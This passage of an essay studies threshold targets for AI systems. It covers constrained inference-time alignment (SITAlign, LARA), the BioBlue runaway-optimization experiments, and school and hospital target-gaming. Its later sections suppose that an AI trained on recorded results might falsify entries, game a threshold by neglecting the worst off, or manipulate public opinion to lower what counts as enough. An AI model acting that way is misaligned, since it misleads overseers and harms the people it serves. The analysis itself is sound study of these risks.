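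SITAlign still maximizes one objective, helpfulness, within limits, as in Ratti and Graves's example of the diabetes meals, so it is also not a satisficer in Armstrong's sense. It sets no level of helpfulness that counts as enough, so Goodhart's law applies to the helpfulness score as it did before.

The main tests vary the threshold but not the strength of the optimization, and SITAlign considers only ten candidate tokens at each step. The impact statement lists a lower risk of over-optimization as a benefit of the approach, but according to the conclusion, future research is needed to find out whether it helps with over-optimization at all.

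### Settling at the edge

A system that maximizes one measure subject to a limit on another will usually end up at the limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show this with a proof and an experiment. Their method, LARA, uses a reward model *r* for helpfulness and a cost model *c* for harmfulness, so a lower cost means a safer response. It looks for the most helpful responses whose average cost is no higher than a limit *τ*. To do this, it puts a price *λ* on harm and ranks responses by:

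*r* − *λc*

If the best price is above zero, the average cost must equal *τ*. If the average cost were lower, the system could reduce the price slightly and gain some helpfulness while staying within the limit, so the original price would not be the best one.

In the experiment, Llama-3.2-3B wrote 20 responses to each prompt, and LARA kept the one with the highest *r* − *λc*. The table shows the results as Chittepu and colleagues tightened the limit.

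| Limit on average cost (*τ*) | Price of harm (*λ*) | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.6 | −4.13 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | – | no solution |

The first two limits have no effect because the most helpful responses already have an average cost of −3.50. As the limit falls from −3.5, the average cost falls with it and stays within 0.15 of it. The gap probably arises because choosing among 20 responses only approximates the behaviour in the proof. At −5.0, no penalty on cost is large enough for this model to meet the limit.

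The same thing would happen to people if an AI system had to meet capability thresholds while maximizing something that competes with them. Suppose a system cuts the health budget of a town of a thousand people as far as it can while keeping every resident's measured health at 5 or above. If the cuts can reach everyone, all the residents will end up at about 5, including those who used to be at 8 or 9.

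This is tolerable if the measure is accurate and 5 is enough. Measurement errors matter most when everyone is right at the threshold. If people's levels are spread between 5 and 10, a small error matters only for those near the bottom, but if everyone measures 5 and the errors are too high as often as too low, about 500 of the thousand residents are actually below the threshold. If the measure overstates the health of people who rarely see a doctor, those people will be the ones below it.

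A safety margin helps. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, raising the required measurement from 5 to 5.8 would reduce the share of people who are really below the threshold to about 5%. But the designer has to know how large the errors are, and a margin does little about heavy-tailed errors or a measure that is badly wrong about one group.

The edge effect depends on the system having something else to maximize. The first two rows of the table show that people can end up well above a threshold when the main goal does not conflict with it. A system whose only goals were the thresholds would have no reason to push anyone down to them, but it would also have no reason to leave people well above them.

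LARA also shows that this kind of threshold, though useful, is close to ordinary maximization. LARA maximizes a weighted combination of helpfulness and harmlessness, and uses the threshold only to choose the weight. The weight is zero when the threshold is easy to meet and rises steeply when the threshold is nearly out of reach.

The limit applies to an average, too. Nine responses with a cost of −6 and one with a cost of 14 average −4, so together they would meet a limit of −4 even though one is very harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that limits on the average can miss rare but severe failures. Nussbaum objects to averages for much the same reason, and a designer who accepted her objection would need a separate limit for each person.

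The experiment used only mild optimization, choosing one response out of 20. By the same reasoning as for quantilizers, this can raise the expected harm that the scores miss to at most 20 times that of the original model. A system that searched through millions of plans would have no comparably useful bound.

Even so, two ways of measuring the result gave different answers. Separate reward and cost models rated the responses as less harmful when the penalty for harm went up. GPT-4o-mini, which rated the same kind of responses from 1 to 10, gave similar ratings whether the penalty was zero, the calibrated value or higher. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized models, which suggests that it was rating overall quality. They may be right, but the cost scores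 may also have improved more than the responses did, and the only way to find out would be to have people read the responses.

### Leaving the target to the model

In SITAlign and LARA, an algorithm outside the language model tracks the threshold. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) instead had the models track it themselves. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, on simple tasks of 100 steps, with ten trials each.

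Some of the tasks imitate homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as its temperature within a healthy range. At each step, the model sees the current level of a quantity and replies with an amount to consume. Consumption raises the level, and random changes push it up or down. Small deviations from the target carry no penalty, but larger ones in either direction do. The model cannot consume a negative amount, so when the level is too high, it has to consume nothing and wait.

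With one quantity, both models mostly succeeded. They had much more trouble with two, even though the two quantities had no effect on each other. The models typically did well for a while and then began to consume far too much of one. In one trial, GPT-4o-mini kept both quantities fairly close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, but by step 96 the second was 232 above its target. In another, the excess grew faster and faster:

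| Step | Amount of the second quantity consumed | Distance above its target |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

Meanwhile, the first quantity stayed close to its target. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, reports that the models usually did not recover once they started behaving this way. The earlier conversation still fit in their context windows.

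Another task had no targets. The model could harvest up to 10 units per step, divided between two goods, and each extra unit of a good earned less than the one before, so the best strategy was to keep the two goods roughly balanced. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku did this for a few steps, then gradually shifted towards the first good until it harvested nothing else. It ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other, when an even split would have given it 615 of each. Adding a sentence about the benefits of balance to the instructions made such failures less common but did not eliminate them.

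Some trials went well to the end, but it is hard to know how common the failures were because Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected extracts and no overall scores. They argue that averages would mislead because the failures begin at different steps and affect different quantities, and averaging could make two lopsided trials look balanced. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but a count of failed trials would not have had this problem.

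### How much BioBlue shows about thresholds

Two features of *BioBlue*'s design weaken it as evidence about capability thresholds. Its homeostasis tasks rewarded consumption as well as penalising models for missing the target, and the instructions told the models to "optimise for the best rewards". Part of the reward therefore encouraged models to keep consuming, so those that consumed too much were not simply ignoring a request to stop once they had enough.

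The payment probably isn't the whole explanation. Pihlakas and colleagues describe the total reward as an inverted U that peaks at the target. If so, a model thousands of units above the target was losing reward, and a competent maximizer would have stopped. The payment also doesn't easily explain why the models coped with one quantity but failed with two.

The targets in *BioBlue* also had upper limits as well as lower ones. A model that ends up 10,984 above a target range has failed badly, but it would meet a minimum set at the same level. The most dramatic failures in the paper would therefore count as successes under Nussbaum's thresholds. They would still be a problem in a real town, where supplies are limited and whatever the system spends on one capability is unavailable for the others. This is another reason to cap the system's own spending.

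The task with two goods is more relevant here because the total was limited and the model let one good run low to accumulate more of the other. If people had needed at least 300 units of each, Claude 3.5 Haiku would have left them with about half the amount they needed of one good. But the task didn't include that minimum, so the trial doesn't show how the model would have handled one.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations. Training that adds up rewards for different goals may have taught the models to concentrate on one. The models may fall back on maximizing when uncertain, or drift into unusual internal states after a long run of similar messages. They may also copy their own recent actions and lose track of the instructions. In the trial in the table, GPT-4o-mini consumed 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units over five consecutive steps, which looks a lot like a text predictor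 continuing a number sequence. A 2026 revision of *BioBlue* favours the copying explanation, but leaves open why the failures occur only when there is more than one objective.

If copying is the cause, the models resemble runaway optimizers without being optimizers. The danger would still be real, because residents who depend on a system for medicine are no better off if it neglects them out of habit. But the remedy would be different, because Armstrong's satisficer might look for ways around a limit, whereas a simple program that blocked consumption above the target range would probably be enough to stop a model stuck in a pattern. Pihlakas and Kuriakose are more interested in why the models fail this way than in such fixes. The fixes matter more to someone building a system, and the scores did end up roughly where the designers wanted them when an algorithm enforced the thresholds.

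Much stronger models have since replaced both of these. In current models, the failures may have disappeared or may take longer to appear. The code for each task is public and only about 250 to 300 lines long, so the trials would be easy to repeat. A version more useful for studying capability thresholds would remove the reward for consumption, replace the target ranges with minimums, limit the total supply and include ten quantities instead of two.

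### Scores and people

Moskovitz and colleagues measured features of GPT-2's sentences. The tests of SITAlign and LARA used ratings that other models gave to chatbot responses, and *BioBlue* tracked numbers in a simulation. None of these experiments measured anyone's capabilities. A response can score high for helpfulness without enabling its reader to do anything new, and one rated harmless may be a refusal to help someone who needed medical advice.

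Following users and recording what they did afterwards would be an improvement, but it would still measure functionings. To measure capabilities, researchers would also have to find out what each person could have done and, because Nussbaum requires capabilities to be secure, whether those options will last.

An AI reading tutor would be a practical place to start, because reading is easier to check than most of the ten capabilities. One version could maximize pupils' average test score, and another could try to bring every pupil up to a minimum score. Teachers who had not seen the scores could then check whether each child can read an unfamiliar page. To test Goodhart's law, the researchers would also have to let both versions optimize long enough to find weaknesses in the test.

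## How threshold targets have worked in schools and hospitals

American schools have already gone through something like the reading-tutor trial, with teachers instead of software. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in January 2002, required each state to test its pupils, choose a score that counted as proficient, and get every pupil to that score by 2014. Schools that kept falling short faced increasing sanctions. In 2004, England gave hospital emergency departments a similar target of dealing with nearly every patient within four hours. Economists have studied both targets, and the four-hour target worked better than its critics expected.

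### Chicago's fifth graders

The economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied Chicago in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). Illinois gave the same state test in 2001, when little depended on it, and in 2002, when it began to count under the new law. They used third-grade scores to sort fifth graders into ten groups by how well they were likely to do, then compared pupils in each group who took the test in 2002 with similar pupils who took it in 2001. They also studied a 1996 city reform that put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms.

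After both reforms, pupils in the middle of the range scored higher in reading and mathematics than similar pupils had before, but roughly the lowest fifth did not. The evidence for pupils at the top was mixed.

Neal and Schanzenbach explain this with a model of a school that divides its effort among pupils and is penalized for each one who fails. To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose the cutoff is 60, each pupil's score varies around an expected score with a standard deviation of 5, and a term of extra help raises any pupil's expected score by 5 points.

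| Expected score without help | Chance of passing without help | Chance of passing with help | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 2% | 16% | 14 |
| 58 | 34% | 73% | 38 |
| 75 | 99.9% | 99.997% | 0.1 |

All four pupils learn the same amount from the help, but helping the pupil at 58 adds nearly 300 times as much to the expected number of passes as helping the pupil at 40. If the state judged the school on its average score, the school would have no reason to prefer one pupil to another. If the state used total shortfall, the pupil at 40 would be at least as good a choice as the pupil at 58.

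Other explanations are possible. The lowest scorers may be harder to teach, and comparing successive year groups can pick up any other change between them. But the results for sixth graders after the 1996 reform suggest that the cutoff matters. These pupils also had to reach a fairly low score to avoid summer school and possibly repeating the year, and their gains extended further down the score range than fifth graders' did.

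The study measures test scores, so its results don't show how much of the gain in the middle was learning and how much was practice for the test. Any target based on test scores would have that problem, but the uneven distribution of the gains suggests that the threshold itself had an effect.

### England's four-hour target

The four-hour target originally required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that fell below 95% in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it received for treating an average patient. Managers who kept missing the target risked losing their jobs.

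Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this style of government "targets and terror". The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell under it from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. This is only a before-and-after comparison. For planned operations, England can be compared with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not publish ratings to shame hospitals or tie sanctions to them. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was reported as waiting more than a year for admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The difference reflects the publicity and threats as well as the thresholds.

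Some of the reported improvement was not real. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Others cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured performance. To meet a related target for getting patients into a bed, some put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds.

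Bevan and Hood also classify the large number of patients who left just before the four-hour mark as gaming. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) studied the same pattern in 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013 and concluded that the target that produced it had saved lives.

They had no control group, because the target covered the whole country and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before it began. Instead, they estimated what would have happened without it from the shape of the data:

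1. They assumed that the target affected only waits between 180 and 400 minutes.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of patients leaving at each time outside that range and extended it across the gap. The curve estimates how many patients would have left at each time without the target.
3. They did the same for outcomes such as deaths. Patients with long waits tend to be sicker, so the researchers worked out the death rate they would expect once these patients had joined the group leaving before four hours, and compared it with the actual rate.

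Waits in the affected range were 21 minutes shorter on average, and patients whose waits the target brought below four hours waited about an hour less. The death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points lower, or 14%, but the effect shrank to about 3% after a year. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, an Institute for Fiscal Studies article based on an earlier version of the research, puts the reduction at around 15,000 deaths in 2012–13.

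Doctors also admitted a larger share of patients, an increase of 4.6 percentage points. Many of these admissions seem to have been a way to end the recorded wait, since the extra patients received little treatment on the wards. The admissions still cost the government money, and total spending per patient rose by about 5%.

Gruber and colleagues tested whether shorter waits or extra admissions were saving lives by looking for groups in which only one of the two varied. Waits and death rates fell more for patients with more serious diagnoses than for other patients, but admissions rose no more. When wards were full, the target led to fewer extra admissions but shortened waits by about as much, and the reduction in deaths hardly changed. Both comparisons suggest that deaths fell because care was faster.

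The estimates assume that the patients whom doctors hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have waited more than four hours. The hurried patients were similar in age and in the share who had come by ambulance, but their medical histories were slightly worse, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. False recording doesn't seem to explain the result either, because Gruber and colleagues found signs of it in less than 1% of records.

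Their method estimates what would happen if the incentive at four hours disappeared but staffing, computer systems and funding stayed the same. It therefore provides little evidence about the effect of the whole policy since 2004, but it comes closer than the comparison between countries to measuring the effect of the threshold itself.

### Effects of the line and effects of measurement

Much of the gaming in English hospitals would have occurred under any measured target. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. A target for the average wait could have led to the same cancellations and delays. It would also have given hospitals a reason to leave patients in ambulances if waits were measured from when patients entered the hospital.

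The four-hour cutoff also affected which patients doctors saw first. When many patients were close to four hours, doctors turned to them, and new arrivals who were likely to need nearly four hours themselves waited longer. Gruber and colleagues found no such increase in waits for new patients likely to leave within three hours. This crowding at the cutoff mostly shifted doctors' time between similar patients.

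A threshold also gives no reward for exceeding it. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood observe that the services aimed to meet this target but not to exceed it, and that some allegedly met it by moving depots from the countryside to towns. A service could then meet its target even if people in rural areas waited longer.

Similarly, once an emergency patient has waited more than four hours, the four-hour target gives the hospital no reason to hurry, even though the patient is still in danger. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes an observational study of more than five million patients in England, which linked delays of six to eight hours before admission to one extra death for every 82 patients.

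Any target can tempt people to falsify records, but a threshold gives them an especially strong incentive to tell small lies near the line. If an ambulance takes 8 minutes and 20 seconds and someone records 7 minutes and 59 seconds, a failure becomes a success. The same lie would lower the average over a thousand calls by about a fiftieth of a second. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" times in this way, which left a spike in recorded times at eight minutes.

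### Why the line worked better for patients than for pupils

Every emergency patient arrives with four hours left before the target is missed, and anyone whose treatment is slow will eventually get close to that limit, however ill they are. The target therefore directs staff attention to each slow case in turn. Pupils, by contrast, start the year at very different distances from the proficiency score, and some have little chance of reaching it.

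Teachers also have more opportunity than doctors to choose whom to help, because they have the same class all year and can look up last year's scores. In the English data, only three or four patients in a department were approaching the limit at any one time, and a typical shift had about 3.5 doctors. Gruber and colleagues think this is why doctors rarely had to pick one patient over another.

Waiting times and test scores also differ as measures. A long wait can itself harm a patient, so a hospital that actually shortens waits does some good even if it cares only about the figures, whereas a school can raise test scores without teaching children anything useful.

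The four-hour target has become more like the school one as hospitals have fallen further behind. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* reports that England has not met the 95% standard since July 2015. *The association between long emergency department stays and inpatient length of stay* reports that major departments dealt with only 55% of patients within four hours in 2023, a record low. The government set lower interim targets of 76% for March 2024 and 78% for 2025–26.

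These targets let a hospital miss the limit for more than a fifth of its patients, and the easiest patients to give up on are those who need a bed, since they tend to wait longest. *Chase 'quick wins' to hit A&E target, hospitals told*, in the health-service trade journal HSJ, reports that hospitals were under pressure to concentrate on children, less sick patients and "near miss breaches" in the last weeks of the financial year. Critics quoted by Patient Safety Learning objected that this ignored the longest waits. The reports don't show that sicker patients waited longer as a result, but the advice follows the same logic as the table of four pupils.

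One response has been to add a second limit at 12 hours. In *March* (2025), the Royal College of Emergency Medicine wrote that incentive schemes for the four-hour and 12-hour limits both seemed to have had an effect, although they left the most harmful problems largely unsolved. A second limit gives hospitals a reason to attend to some patients who have already waited past the first, and with enough limits the target would start to resemble a measure of total shortfall.

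### From managers to AI systems

An AI system that applied the headcount rule to a town's health would be in the teacher's position, because residents start at different levels and some may take years to reach the threshold. A teacher has only a rough idea of who is close to passing, but the system could estimate the resources each resident would need to reach the threshold and start with those who need the least. It would probably neglect the worst off more consistently than any school did, and it could do so without cheating.

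The comparison between AI systems and managers is weakest on motives. Bevan and Hood argue that gaming depends on motive as well as opportunity. They distinguish people who report their own failures, people who try honestly, people who game the figures when they have reason to, and people who reject the goal altogether. Fear of dismissal can push honest staff into gaming. An AI system has no job to lose, but if its developers train it on the recorded results, training will favour whatever improves those results, including false entries if the system can make them. Training could therefore produce similar behaviour.

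One common kind of gaming may not affect capability thresholds. Soviet factory managers avoided beating their targets by much because planners would demand more the next year. A capability threshold depends on what people need, so good results this year would not raise it.

The English evidence gives less support for using a threshold as an AI's only goal. Gruber and colleagues assume that hospitals already care, at least in part, about their patients' survival, and that this limits how far they will shift care from one patient to another. Staff treat someone with a knife wound at once, regardless of the four-hour target. The 14% fall in deaths is therefore evidence for giving a threshold to people who already care about the outcome. An AI system whose only goal was to meet the four-hour target would lack that restraint.

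The people supervising an AI system could have the same conflict of interest as the British government. Ministers wanted good figures, and Bevan and Hood found that nobody systematically audited the data behind them. A company that sells an AI system on its results would have a similar reason not to check those results closely. Bevan and Hood recommend independent data audits, in-person visits, and some uncertainty about when and how inspectors will check. All three measures could apply to an AI system that allocates public services.

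Designers can also test an AI system in a way that nobody could test a school. They can give it one town's records twice, changing only one resident's health from just below the threshold to far below it, and see whether that person loses their place in the queue.

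## Where the thresholds should be set and who sets them

The examples so far came with thresholds already set: a health level of 5 for Ana, a test score of 60 for a pupil, and four hours for an emergency patient. Someone has to choose these numbers. The choice is hard for the central capabilities because there are serious objections to both low and high thresholds, and some philosophers doubt that any exact line can be defended.

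### Too low or too high

*Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (Nielsen, 2017) describes a dilemma for anyone who thinks justice is about having enough. A low threshold might require only that people have food, shelter and safety. Someone who aims only for this has no objection to a vast gap between the super-rich and people who barely have those things. A high threshold might require that people are content with their lives. A mildly dissatisfied lawyer then falls below it along with someone who is starving, so being below the threshold no longer indicates urgent need.

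Nussbaum (2011) argues in *The Central Capabilities*, a chapter of *Creating Capabilities*, that a threshold can be set too high or too low. If no nation can reach it, capabilities will conflict everywhere, and no amount of ingenuity will resolve the conflicts. If it is very low, nations will meet it easily but give people less than human dignity seems to require.

The dilemma is worse for an AI system. A low threshold is safer for the system to aim at, because it is more likely to lie below the point where the system's measures fail, but it may be too low for the people the system serves.

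The level of the threshold also affects which rule makes sense. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, discusses an example from Liam Shields in which 1 means extremely badly off, 100 means very well off, and the threshold is 100. Kendall is at 99 and Kylie is at 1. Under the headcount rule, it is better to raise Kendall by one unit than to raise Kylie by 98, which seems plainly wrong. But if the threshold marks survival after a grave injury, the same rule means saving as many lives as possible. A designer therefore can't choose the rule before setting the threshold.

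Shields's own answer to the dilemma is that once people have enough, the reasons to help them are different but do not disappear. The threshold can then be moderate, because inequality above it still matters. Nielsen objects that Shields says too little about how to weigh the different reasons. If having enough is only one of several considerations, a strong enough reason of another kind could justify leaving someone below the threshold.

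### Nussbaum's answer

Nussbaum wants each nation to choose a level that is "aspirational but not utopian". Those who write the constitution, the judges who interpret it and the legislators who propose laws under it choose the level.

Nussbaum (2015), in *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, gives Indian schooling as an example. In 2010, India made primary and secondary education an enforceable constitutional right, although many of its schools were in a miserable state. The goal was realistic because a few states, notably Kerala and Tamil Nadu, had already enrolled nearly every child in elementary school through flexible hours, less corruption and a free midday meal.

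One rough way to set a threshold is to use the best level that a place with similar resources has already reached. But if one state has excellent schools and another has excellent clinics, it doesn't follow that any state could afford both.

Nussbaum gives two reasons for setting ambitious goals. The first is that nobody knows what is possible without trying. Few people in 1970, for example, would have guessed that same-sex marriage would be legal in the United States by 2015. The second is that people tend to despair and stop trying if they have no bold goal. This second reason applies to citizens but not to an AI system, which needs no encouragement.

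A country could therefore keep the high threshold in its constitution and give the AI system a lower one for now. Nussbaum accepts interim steps of this kind, such as giving all children equal access to primary school before the country can offer everyone secondary school. A lower threshold that applies to everyone still obliges the system to help the people who are worst off, unlike England's interim hospital targets, which lowered the share of patients covered.

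Nussbaum leaves open whether poorer countries may set lower thresholds. Allowing this seems disrespectful to people born in them. Requiring the same level everywhere would oblige richer countries to pay part of the cost, and might override a nation's right to decide for itself. By 2015 she thought that no country should have to settle for a lower threshold for lack of money if richer countries have it. But she insisted that aid must not bypass a country's democratic process, and she took seriously the economist Angus Deaton's argument that most aid does more harm than good. She admits it is unclear how to achieve a common threshold in practice.

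A company that offers one AI system in many countries has to decide whether thresholds can differ between them. In London and Heidari's model, a threshold may vary with a person's characteristics but not with wealth or nationality, whereas Nussbaum allows thresholds to differ between nations within limits. The company has no electorate to consult about which view to adopt. Nussbaum notes a similar problem for the world as a whole, which has no government accountable to everyone that could specify the thresholds.

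### Whether an exact line is arbitrary

A common objection to thresholds is that nothing distinguishes the chosen level from the levels just above and below it, so there is no clear reason why 5 is enough but 4.9 is not.

Timmer replies that the reason for caring about a good sometimes also fixes the threshold. If we care about food because it nourishes people, the threshold is the amount that keeps them well nourished. In other cases, an exact threshold is unnecessary. After the tsunami of December 2004, nobody needed a precise definition of basic needs to see that many survivors in Indonesia and Sri Lanka could not meet theirs. Timmer also points out that anyone who distinguishes a range of deprivation from a range of sufficiency has already accepted a threshold, even if its position is vague.

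These replies defend the theory well but are less useful to a designer, because an optimizer also needs instructions for the unclear cases. Timmer suggests three ways to treat people in the unclear zone: count them as below the threshold, put the burden of proof on whoever says they are above it, or let officials decide. The first only replaces a vague line with an exact one at the top of the zone. The other two rely on human judgment, which is feasible with fifty residents in the zone but not with fifty million.

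How much the exact threshold matters depends on the rule. Suppose people agree that the threshold for health is between 4 and 6. Ana is at 2, Ben is at 5.5, and a clinic can raise one of them by one unit.

| Threshold | Shortfall rule | Headcount rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Help Ana | No preference |
| 5 | Help Ana | No preference |
| 6 | Help Ana | Help Ben |

Under the shortfall rule, the disagreement makes no difference. Even with a threshold of 6, helping Ana reduces the total shortfall by 1, while helping Ben reduces it by only 0.5. Under the headcount rule, who gets treatment depends on whether the threshold is 6. A designer can test a real system the same way, by trying every threshold that reasonable people defend and referring a decision to humans only when the choice of threshold changes the result. The arbitrariness objection is serious mainly in those cases.

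### Dignity and freedom from duress

Nussbaum sets the threshold at the level a person needs for a life worthy of human dignity. She concedes that dignity is a vague idea and warns against treating it as a self-evident foundation. Anyone who wants to include something in the threshold has to explain how it connects to other entitlements. To those who doubt that play is important enough, for example, she points to women who work all day and then do all the housework and caring. The lack of leisure damages their health, their friendships and their chance to take part in politics.

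Setting thresholds by dignity leads to different decisions than setting them by satisfaction. Many children with severe cognitive disabilities might be satisfied without much education, but the American court cases that opened public schools to them relied partly on the idea that leaving a child's mind undeveloped fails to respect the child's dignity. A designer can conclude from this idea that satisfaction surveys are the wrong measure and that schooling must be available to these children, but cannot determine how many hours of schooling are enough.

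In *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, Nielsen and Axelsen (2017) build on their earlier idea that people have enough when they are free from duress, meaning "significant pressure against succeeding in central areas of life". They divide capabilities into three kinds, according to whether the value of one person's level depends on other people's levels.

| Kind of capability | Examples | What counts as enough |
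|---|---|---|
| Bodily needs | Nourishment, health, shelter | A decent level, whatever others have |
| Individual agency | Education, critical thinking, attachment to others | A reasonable level, though its usefulness may depend on what others have |
| Social life | Voting, religious freedom, status | Roughly the same as everyone else |

The form of a threshold should depend on the kind of capability it covers. A threshold for health can be a fixed number, but a threshold for social status, like Nussbaum's for voting, has to be relative to what other people have. Inequality in status can also push someone below a fixed threshold for health. Nielsen and Axelsen cite Michael Marmot's research, which found that people with lower social standing and less control over their lives have worse health.

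The second row creates a difficulty for a bounded target. Suppose an AI system tutors half of a town's school leavers to a much higher standard, and employers respond by asking for more qualifications. The other half have learned as much as before but can no longer get the jobs their education used to open to them. By helping some people, the system has raised the amount of schooling that counts as enough and created new shortfalls among the rest.

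Nielsen and Axelsen are confident about the numbers only in clear cases. They say that an average life span of 55 years, the figure they give for Malawi, is plainly insufficient. A wide range of higher figures remains open to argument, and deciding when pressure becomes "significant" is much the same problem as deciding what is enough.

### What the axioms provide

Economists have tried to derive the threshold from general principles. In their headcount proof, Chambers and Ye derive a threshold rather than assuming one. Their conditions allow only two grades, which divide everything a person could have into sufficient and insufficient. If more of a good never makes society worse off, adding to a sufficient share leaves it sufficient.

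The proof establishes the form of the threshold but not where it should be set. Minimums of 1,200 and 2,400 calories a day both satisfy the conditions. Even an empty set, in which nobody ever has enough, satisfies the main conditions, so Chambers and Ye need an extra condition to exclude it.

In principle, a designer could use the theorem to find the threshold by asking people to suppose that everyone has 2,400 calories a day and one person drops to 2,200. The designer would ask whether society is worse off, then ask the same about a drop from 2,200 to 2,000, and so on. Anyone who accepts the theorem's conditions can answer yes only once, at the step that crosses the threshold. But many people would probably answer yes several times, since going from hungry to starving is also a loss. Their answers would show that they reject the conditions, and the designer would still have no number for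 the threshold.

Basili and colleagues begin with yes-or-no grades for individuals and reach a similar result. If a grading treats people alike, judges each person separately and never marks someone down for having more, it is equivalent to a threshold or a set of alternative thresholds. They find earlier work "almost silent" on who chooses the threshold. Among the exceptions, Roger Crisp appeals to an impartial and compassionate observer, and Timmer, in later work, appeals to fair democratic procedures.

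Basili and colleagues propose setting thresholds by vote. Each participant submits the threshold they think is right, and a majority rule combines the submissions. With a single capability, this gives the median. If five residents propose 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the result is 5. An average would give 5.4, and the resident who wants 6 could raise it to exactly 6 by claiming to want 9. The same false claim would leave the median at 5. Basili and colleagues prove that, with an odd number of voters, nobody gains by misreporting, provided that everyone prefers thresholds closer to their own.

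When there is more than one capability, a majority vote can produce a standard that no voter proposed. Suppose three residents propose minimums for health and education of (5, 7), (7, 5) and (6, 6). The first and third residents would accept (6, 7) as enough, and the second and third would accept (7, 6). Only the third would accept (6, 6). A majority therefore accepts either (6, 7) or (7, 6), which lets a little more health make up for a little less education. Each resident's proposal had ruled out such trade-offs, as Nussbaum does. Voting on each capability separately would avoid them, but the result would be (6, 6), which two of the three residents consider too low.

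Of these approaches, only the vote reliably yields a number. The harmlessness cutoff in the SITAlign experiments also came from judgments, in that case GPT-4's judgments of sample responses. Residents could similarly judge descriptions of lives, which may be easier than proposing levels on an abstract scale.

### When AI shapes what people think is enough

The median rule protects the result against people who misstate their opinions, but not against anything that changes those opinions. If someone persuades the resident who proposed 5 that 4 is enough, the median falls to 4, even if the other four residents don't change their proposals.

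An AI system could have an incentive to lower the public's view of what is enough. Suppose a town's threshold for health is 5 and 100 residents are between 4 and 5. If the public comes to accept 4 as enough, the system's record improves by 100 people without anyone receiving treatment. Training on that record would favour any behaviour that lowered public expectations, such as describing long waits and mild untreated pain as normal. Thresholds were supposed to avoid the problem of adaptive preferences, but it returns through the process that sets them.

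Opinion could also drift without any such incentive. If residents ask AI systems what care they can reasonably expect, and the answers reflect the care that already exists, the public may come to see that level of care as enough. Opinion could drift upwards too. A company paid for each service its system provides would benefit if people came to think they needed more, and the system might then never reach its target. The size of these effects is an empirical question, but because they are possible, the procedure for changing a threshold is as important as its initial level.

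One response is to fix the thresholds in advance, which Nussbaum came to favour for some freedoms. She used to think that a nation's history could justify a lower threshold for free speech, and she defended Germany's ban on antisemitic publications on that ground. After a series of bans in India on books about Hinduism, including a struggle over Wendy Doniger's *The Hindus*, she concluded that people who want to suppress challenging speech are likely to abuse any exception based on history. She now defends a high and nearly invariant threshold for freedom of speech, religion and association in all nations.

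The argument also applies to AI, since a system or its owner could exploit any permission to adjust the target. It is strongest for the capabilities that people need to deliberate at all, such as free speech, political participation and a basic education. If the threshold for nutrition drifts too low, citizens can notice and raise it, but they may not be able to if the threshold for free speech has fallen too.

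The argument for allowing thresholds to be revised is that fixed ones can be wrong or become outdated. Adam Smith admired the elementary schooling available in eighteenth-century Scotland, but Nussbaum points out that someone with only that much education would now be shut out of most jobs. For centuries, people failed to see that a wife's right to refuse sex was part of bodily integrity. Sen opposes a permanent list of capabilities partly for this reason. Nussbaum herself changed her mind about free speech, and a machine built on her earlier view would have kept the exception she now rejects.

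A designer can combine the two by controlling what kind of evidence may change a threshold. India's rules for school meals are a useful model. They specify calories and grams of protein, and officials update them periodically to reflect medical knowledge and what is currently possible. Medical findings about children's growth don't depend much on what parents are used to, so they are a fairly safe reason to revise a threshold. Revising it to reflect what is currently possible is riskier, because a system that controls the budget affects what is possible. Tying the education threshold to the job market has the same weakness if AI is changing which jobs exist.

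As a safeguard, Nussbaum's approach does not derive value from existing preferences. In arguments about what is central, she holds that the quality of the argument counts, not how many people support it. So if most residents say they are content with less, it doesn't follow that less is enough. Someone who wants to lower the threshold for health would have to show that people at the lower level can still work, learn and take part in politics.

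But this safeguard protects the list of capabilities better than it protects the threshold levels. Nussbaum gives democratic politics an essential role in setting the levels, and legislatures decide by vote. Someone also has to judge which arguments are good, and AI systems may have influenced those judges too. A threshold should change if a system persuades people with accurate evidence that a lower level is harmless, but not if it persuades them with a clever argument that is wrong. People may find it hard to tell these cases apart when the system argues better than they do.

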